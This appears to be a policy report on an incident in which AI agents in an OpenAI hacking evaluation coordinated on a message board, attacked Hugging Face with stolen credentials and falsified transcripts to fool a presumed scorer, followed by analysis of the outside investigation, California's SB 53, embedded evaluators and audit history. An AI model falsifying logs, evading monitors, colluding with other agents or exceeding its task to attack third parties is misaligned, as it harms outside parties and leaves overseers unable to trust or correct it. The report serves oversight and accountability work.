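The analysis contained errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that other errors remained. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

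GPT-5.6 Sol also described the agents' behaviour too charitably. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocuous description, but the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

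This bias is harder to deal with than the errors. Checking more samples will catch random mistakes, but a second copy of the same model is likely to share the first one's bias, while a model from another developer might not. OpenAI would be reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers, though the analysis would probably have been weaker. The investigators mention using only OpenAI's models.

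The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, since it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

The report's findings therefore vary in strength. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board rests largely on a simple text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers and most of the statements about the agents' goals depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification.

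### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries the agents had falsified. A falsified entry might show a different command from the one the computer had run, or a result the command had not produced. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and were developing ways to fool it. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to mislead people.

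The 7% figure counts every transcript with at least one false entry, so it is not the share of the evidence that was false. All the cases that the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. But 96 is a minimum, because the search missed several falsifications that the investigators knew about from other evidence, and the most skilful ones would be the hardest to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had learned to hide its traces completely, they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill as well. This argument is good for the transcripts they had but weaker for the message board, which OpenAI copied only on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it.

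The agents' written reasoning provided a partial check. A search found no sign that they had manipulated it, and some agents wrote there that a false entry had worked. Accountants face a similar problem and ask the bank to confirm a client's balance instead of accepting the client's statement. Auditors of AI agents will need an equivalent, such as a second log that the agents cannot reach.

### What they found and what they could not ask

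Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer they thought was checking their methods. This finding corrected OpenAI's explanation, reported by KQED, that the models attacked because Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. OpenAI was not using a scorer that checked methods, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

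If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, hiding them better might have prevented the incident. Cotra told Axios that relying on stronger test environments is a "losing battle" if more capable models keep the same motives.

The investigators also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board beforehand joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. They searched for agents that had tried to warn a person and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be attacked in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

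The terms also barred the investigators from examining whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies either. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

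The most important omission from the investigators' report is an account of OpenAI's decisions. Agents were already leaving one another messages on 26 June, when one first gained administrator rights. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI began a security investigation and paused some tests. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were exchanging messages again. The investigators had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had handled the earlier warning signs, so they did not report who approved the restart or what those people knew. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but had not really discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

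### The dispute over independence

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. OpenAI had brought them in during its own inquiry, given them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made nine researchers available for questions. Outside testers usually get much less access before a model's release.

Some readers online denied that the report was independent at all. They objected that OpenAI had set the dates, supplied both the evidence and the model that analysed it, and kept the right to redact. They also objected that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited again. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn once they saw that the agents' cooperation had begun before the period they could study properly. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data, and that a limited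 outside report was much better than only the company's account.

The investigators provided some of the best evidence for the critics in a footnote. They wrote that they were aware their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Any auditor whose client can choose not to rehire it faces similar pressure, though few describe it in their reports.

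The three can fairly be called independent in how they reached their conclusions, but not in how the scope was set. Withdrawing would have kept their names off a restricted inquiry, but the public would probably have learned less about the agents' motive and the falsified transcripts. Their check for missing evidence and their statement about redactions are worth copying, unlike the practice of letting a company choose the dates. METR's later agreements for longer-term access to Anthropic and OpenAI also depended on the companies' consent, and Cotra told Axios that the industry needed uniformly enforced rules.

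### Why California's law did not require a report

California already had a law on AI incidents. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, the term covers four kinds of event:

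- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

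A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the law's definition to the incident in July. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which left only the fourth kind of incident. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running.

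They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August report strengthened the case for deception. Agents had falsified transcripts and often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's. But they were mostly trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as subverting OpenAI's monitoring. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since this attack fell far short of causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. At a hearing on 10 August, before the investigators published, a state emergency official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

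The public would have learned almost nothing from a mandatory report anyway. Such a report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The act exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state's yearly summaries, due from 2027, must be anonymised. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of unexpected events and failed safeguards even when nobody is hurt, and giving officials the power to investigate.

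SB 53 also does not require outside audits. Large developers only have to describe their approach to using outside assessors and summarise how far those assessors were involved with each new model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits every year.

Other states have already copied the definition. Arnold and Llerena found identical wording in the laws of New York and Illinois, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in both, which is strong evidence of copying. Amending California's law alone would leave the same gap in the other two states. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked the state to toughen it.

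### How an air accident investigator works

Airlines in the United States have to report much more than AI developers do. They must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. The Board's legal powers also differ greatly from the terms at OpenAI:

| | Investigation at OpenAI | NTSB |
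|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI, by invitation | The Board, under federal law |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | The Board |
| Evidence | What OpenAI chose to supply on request | The Board can enter sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Witnesses | OpenAI staff who made time | The Board can compel testimony |
| Resources | Free use of OpenAI's models | Public funds |
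| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The Board decides, with legal protection for trade secrets |

An investigator with these powers could have questioned whoever approved the restart on 7 July and followed the evidence back to May.

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates for technical knowledge, so it lets the airline and the manufacturer send specialists to help establish the facts. They can propose findings, but the Board's staff do the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. Courts cannot admit the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes. AI investigators could benefit from the same protection, since the three at OpenAI worried that a critical report would make companies less open.

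Flight recorders also make the Board's work easier. The law requires airliners to carry them, and they are built to survive a crash. OpenAI's transcripts, by contrast, were working records that the agents under investigation had been able to falsify.

Under the voluntary arrangement, Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after agreeing on terms, while the NTSB commonly takes one to two years to finish a major investigation. An AI company may replace its models several times in two years, so a statutory investigator for AI would have to publish findings in stages, as the NTSB does with its preliminary reports.

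## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, within weeks of the outside investigation at OpenAI, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators for more than a few days. No law required this, so the companies and the evaluators had to write the terms themselves.

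### The promises of September

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each leading company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

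Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which seems to require less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably meet that description by allowing ten days of testing through an API, as several already did. The White House wanted the industry to police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official who complained that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything" and needed to reach a consensus on what they wanted.

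On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

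METR could draw on a pilot it ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could go into the public report, but had no editorial control over the report itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opened with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

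### The terms at each company

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR staff had started work under the new arrangement. There were six of them, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo has published the most useful account of OpenAI's terms, so the table compares its agreement with METR's at Anthropic:

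| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Four claims about whether models secretly work against OpenAI |
| Staff interviews | About fifteen for METR's first assessment | Allowed, with limits on what Apollo can publish from them |
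| Resources from the company | Free use of models, but no payment | Tools and computing power |
| Veto over publication | No | No, and OpenAI cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR published its first assessment of Anthropic a week after finishing the work, so Anthropic's review can't have delayed publication for long.

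The largest difference is in access. OpenAI wrote that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 recommendation that assessors receive only the minimum access necessary. An evaluator with an employee's access is much more likely to come across a problem that nobody had thought to ask about than one who gets a list of materials chosen for a particular question.

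Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not fulfill Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the promise. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible, but thought that citing only the Accord made OpenAI look as if it was retreating from the promise. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen access.

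Anthropic gives evaluators different levels of access too. METR has the most, while the others, including Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

### Four organisations, different jobs

Apollo's work comes closest to an audit because it starts from four claims that it can compare with evidence. The claims concern subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. They are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

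A single reliable record of an attempt would refute the third claim. OpenAI had already told METR in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to hide misbehaviour, so whether the claim holds must depend heavily on which models and dates it covers. The first claim is harder to check because training might reward subversion indirectly, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

OpenAI intends METR to do two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run. This is a sensible place to start and much better than testing only the finished model, but it would not reveal a problem that arose in a smaller run. The second assessment would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents,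 though OpenAI and METR had only a preliminary agreement on it.

Goodfire's role is further from auditing. It will analyse the internals of models during training and help to debug them. OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work and relayed a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance.

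### What employees can tell an evaluator

Records don't show everything that happens in a company, so evaluators need to talk to the people who work there. Apollo can do that at OpenAI, but it cannot publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week to finish an experiment. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. If the logs are incomplete, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

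There are decent reasons for such a rule. Employees can be wrong, and the company can later be held to a formal attestation. A refusal is also informative, if Apollo can say enough about the subject for readers to understand it. But interviews are most valuable when they reveal something the company never wrote down, and in those cases the rule lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish it. Apollo may be able to ask about management decisions, which the August investigators' terms ruled out, but it could have trouble publishing the answers.

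Relations between OpenAI's staff and outside evaluators were already tense. On 9 October the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

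Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. Either way, anyone at OpenAI who now wants to raise a concern with Apollo has to guess what is allowed, unless the company has set out clearly what staff may tell an assessor. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the terms of the November agreements unacceptable.

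### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

In its first long assessment inside Anthropic, METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, progress could become too fast for the company to keep its models safe.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their work came to roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators who visited OpenAI.

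The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
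| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The third row supports that caution, because an analyst could reach 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, without making a mistake. METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

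The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure, and METR was unsure how the scores relate to wider abilities. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but doesn't mention that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

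METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's contribution would be about a quarter of a year, and if it is 3 times as fast, 1.6 years. These results deserve little weight because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and the 80% share is a guess.

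METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Even in this assessment, METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making its models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion about this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But Amodei had presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify promises to slow down, and the division of computing power is one of the few relevant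 facts an evaluator could check with numbers.

### Whether a warning threshold had been crossed

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic itself had written on the subject in its August Risk Report, a regular document in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe. In May, METR had reviewed the same part of the previous report, from February, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

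METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable about the August version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it thought the models could plausibly have crossed already.

The disagreement seems to have been about how close AI had come to doubling the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR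 calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Readers needed both to judge whether a warning had been triggered. No amount of testing Claude could have revealed these omissions, so finding them is the clearest benefit so far of letting an evaluator read internal documents.

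METR's October estimate can't settle the question about July because it covers a later period and measures how fast the models were improving from all causes, not just AI. A threshold also works poorly when the best available measurement could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic could have been above the threshold or well below it, and no evaluator could have proved either.

### Narrow redactions and missing evidence

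Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. According to METR, Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

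METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR had seen but could not describe. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert who saw the same evidence might reasonably have reached a different view.

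A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the unredacted report. Legislators who read it in confidence could check the reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors, though they would need expert help to check it well.

Anthropic and METR appear to contradict each other about how much Anthropic may redact. In October, Anthropic said it could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information" in METR's post. The most likely explanation is timing, because METR began the assessment on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and METR's statement refers only to that post. The narrow categories may apply only to work that METR started later.

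Narrower rights might not have changed this report much, though. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and an evaluator needs both to explain why research is speeding up. The same rule might remove hardly anything from a report on whether staff follow safety procedures. So a company can truthfully call its redaction right narrow, because it covers few kinds of information, and still use it to remove most of the evidence on one subject. METR's first report on work begun after 15 October should show which explanation matters more.

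Anthropic had held a veto over a review that METR published only a fortnight earlier, on 20 October. That review covered another section of the August Risk Report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto under the embedding arrangement.

A veto can hide more from readers than a broad right to redact, because the public may never learn that a vetoed report existed. Under the November terms, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions therefore brought Anthropic unwelcome attention, since the coverage was about them as much as about the finding. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The August investigators had similarly worried about discouraging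 later invitations.

METR and Anthropic handled this differently in METR's spring reviews. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted text and assessing the company's redactions against four criteria. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February report that included five passages the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In both cases METR judged cuts that Anthropic had made to its own report, whereas in November Anthropic made cuts to METR's report.

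### Evidence first, verification later

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July incident, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing companies' claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. As a result, the companies' safety claims are too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

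Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence instead. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Scientists elsewhere would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge the difficult questions for themselves.

Cotra expects three benefits from detailed published reports. Companies would learn from one another's safety work, since competitors can't easily share detailed information in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, which they can't do if both publish only a verdict.

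This fits the EU's first audits of online platforms, which mostly ended up checking paperwork. METR has also been careful about the word "audit". The earlier post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or provides meaningful oversight.

Some claims, however, are specific enough to verify now. Even without a science of loss of control, an evaluator could check whether a company has paused a training run or kept a monitor switched on. Early audits in Europe also support this, since they exposed companies' private benchmarks. Verification and investigation can go on together, provided that a company doesn't present a finding about its procedures as a finding that its models are safe.

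Secrecy is a bigger problem for Cotra's plan, which depends on publishing details that competitors can use. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep competitors from using such details. Transparency and secrecy are compatible for some subjects. A company can describe how it monitors its agents without helping a rival train a stronger model, though the description might help an agent evade the monitor. The two seem to conflict directly for research speed, because evidence of how fast a company is improving its models includes how it is improving them. Cotra accepts that redactions will make perfect transparency impossible. The report on the July incident left out the investigators' prompts and code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as its authors could. METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard.

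*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how to make sure that the new access leads to useful results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR had by far its best access yet at Anthropic, but outsiders can repeat very little of what it did there.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

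Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic gives it, which Anthropic can withdraw. The evidence on independence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, living with or dating someone at the audited company would be a conflict of interest.

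Curi also reports that one of the lead investigators of the July incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top companies, and critics also criticized individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others said that the field had always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

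During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure and review are reasonable safeguards, but in many professions the person would have been taken off the project.

The published record is some evidence that METR judges independently. METR told readers in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, disagreed with the company about the threshold in November, and noted the redactions at the top of its report. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have done none of these. But the record can't show whether METR softened criticisms or chose not to ask some questions, which is where social ties are most likely to have an effect.

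Money and staff are the easier problems. In August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which should pay for many more evaluators if it can find them. But it can do nothing about the third objection. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, and OpenAI can do the same with all four organisations it invited. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, similarly complained to Curi that voluntary disclosure in general rested only on the companies' goodwill.

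### Terms that spread and terms that changed

Companies and evaluators have already reused some of these arrangements. In March one METR employee published the results of three weeks spent attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI then agreed in principle to another exercise. This is a clear case of copying, since METR worked on both exercises and kept the same format.

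OpenAI's terms for the August investigation and Anthropic's terms for the assessment published in November also both let the company redact any non-public information. Each company had its own reasons to want this right, so neither needed to copy the other. But METR was party to both agreements, and accepting the term from one company would have made it harder to refuse the other.

METR's response to the companies' right to redact also seems to be spreading. METR stated what companies had redacted in its spring pilot and in the August investigation, and set out its general approach in October. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI now lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI had already accepted a comparable statement from METR in August, which makes it more likely that the idea came from METR, though only the private drafts could confirm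 this.

Other terms have lasted a few weeks at most. Altman promised employee-level access on 12 September, and nine weeks later OpenAI offered selected materials for agreed questions. Anthropic's veto applied to a review published on 20 October but not to the assessment published on 5 November. The first change restricted evaluators and the second gave them more freedom, so the terms were still open to negotiation. Apollo's rule about attestations is newer than both changes, and no other evaluator is known to have accepted it. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. Its two reports should show how often OpenAI declined to confirm what OpenAI employees had said.

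## Who pays and supervises auditors: company accounts, factory pollution and a proposal for AI

The agreements that let evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are too new to show which of their terms will last. Audits of company accounts and factory pollution have a longer record, and in both fields the audited companies originally chose and paid their own auditors. US legislators have kept that arrangement for company accounts for more than ninety years and tried to make it safe through supervision. In India, a group of economists and a pollution regulator replaced it at about half of 473 factories and measured what changed.

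### How the laws of the 1930s left the client paying

According to Brundage and colleagues, modern auditing of accounts emerged in the nineteenth century, when investors were sending money across borders to ventures such as US railways. By the time of the 1929 stock market crash, most large companies on the New York Stock Exchange already hired accountants to check their books, although no federal law required it. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to have their accounts certified by an independent accountant. A second law in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which extended the requirement to listed companies' annual reports.

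Senators had considered using government auditors instead. Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of accountants, told them that private accountants should do the work. When a senator asked who audited the accountants, Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress required auditors to be independent but let each company keep choosing and paying its own auditor.

Auditors' methods changed much faster than their source of income. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, mostly inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had followed the normal practice of the time, which did not include inspecting warehouses. Within a year the profession told auditors to watch companies count their inventory and to ask customers to confirm their debts. That reform did not require any audit firm to lose a client, whereas a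 change in who paid would have affected every firm's business.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years and kept large debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million a year for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

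Brundage and colleagues describe two ways this money compromised the audit. Andersen was checking work that its own consultants had helped to design, and the firm rewarded its staff for keeping clients satisfied. The consulting also meant that an auditor who lost Enron as a client over a disputed accounting entry would have cost the firm $52 million a year instead of $25 million.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC that registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. These are the main changes for companies listed in the United States:

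| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor | The audited company | The audited company |
| Who hires the auditor | Often the company's managers | A committee of directors who are independent of the managers |
| Consulting for audit clients | Mostly allowed | Many kinds banned, and the rest need the committee's approval |
| Who inspects audit firms | Other audit firms | The PCAOB |
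| How long one firm can stay | No limit, but the partner in charge changed after seven years | No limit, but the partner in charge changes after five years |

Congress set up central payment for the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, but did not extend it to the auditors themselves. A compulsory levy on listed companies funds most of the PCAOB's budget, so no company can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection.

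Client payment meets this report's test for lock-in, because its defects were front-page news in 2002 and those in charge could have changed it. But it may have survived for other reasons. Investors can sue an auditor who misses a fraud, which gives audit firms some reason to resist their clients, and nobody had tried a different payment system on a large scale. Legislators may reasonably have preferred a flawed system with better supervision to an untested one.

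Supervision has not solved the problem. Brundage and colleagues report that the PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors being careless and ticking boxes, which could lead them to miss serious faults. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", but the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud.

### The overseer in 2026

The PCAOB still operates, but its position is less secure than that of the firms it inspects. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate. In July 2026 the board asked for comments on its goals for the next four years (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*). A month later it was reorganising and planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

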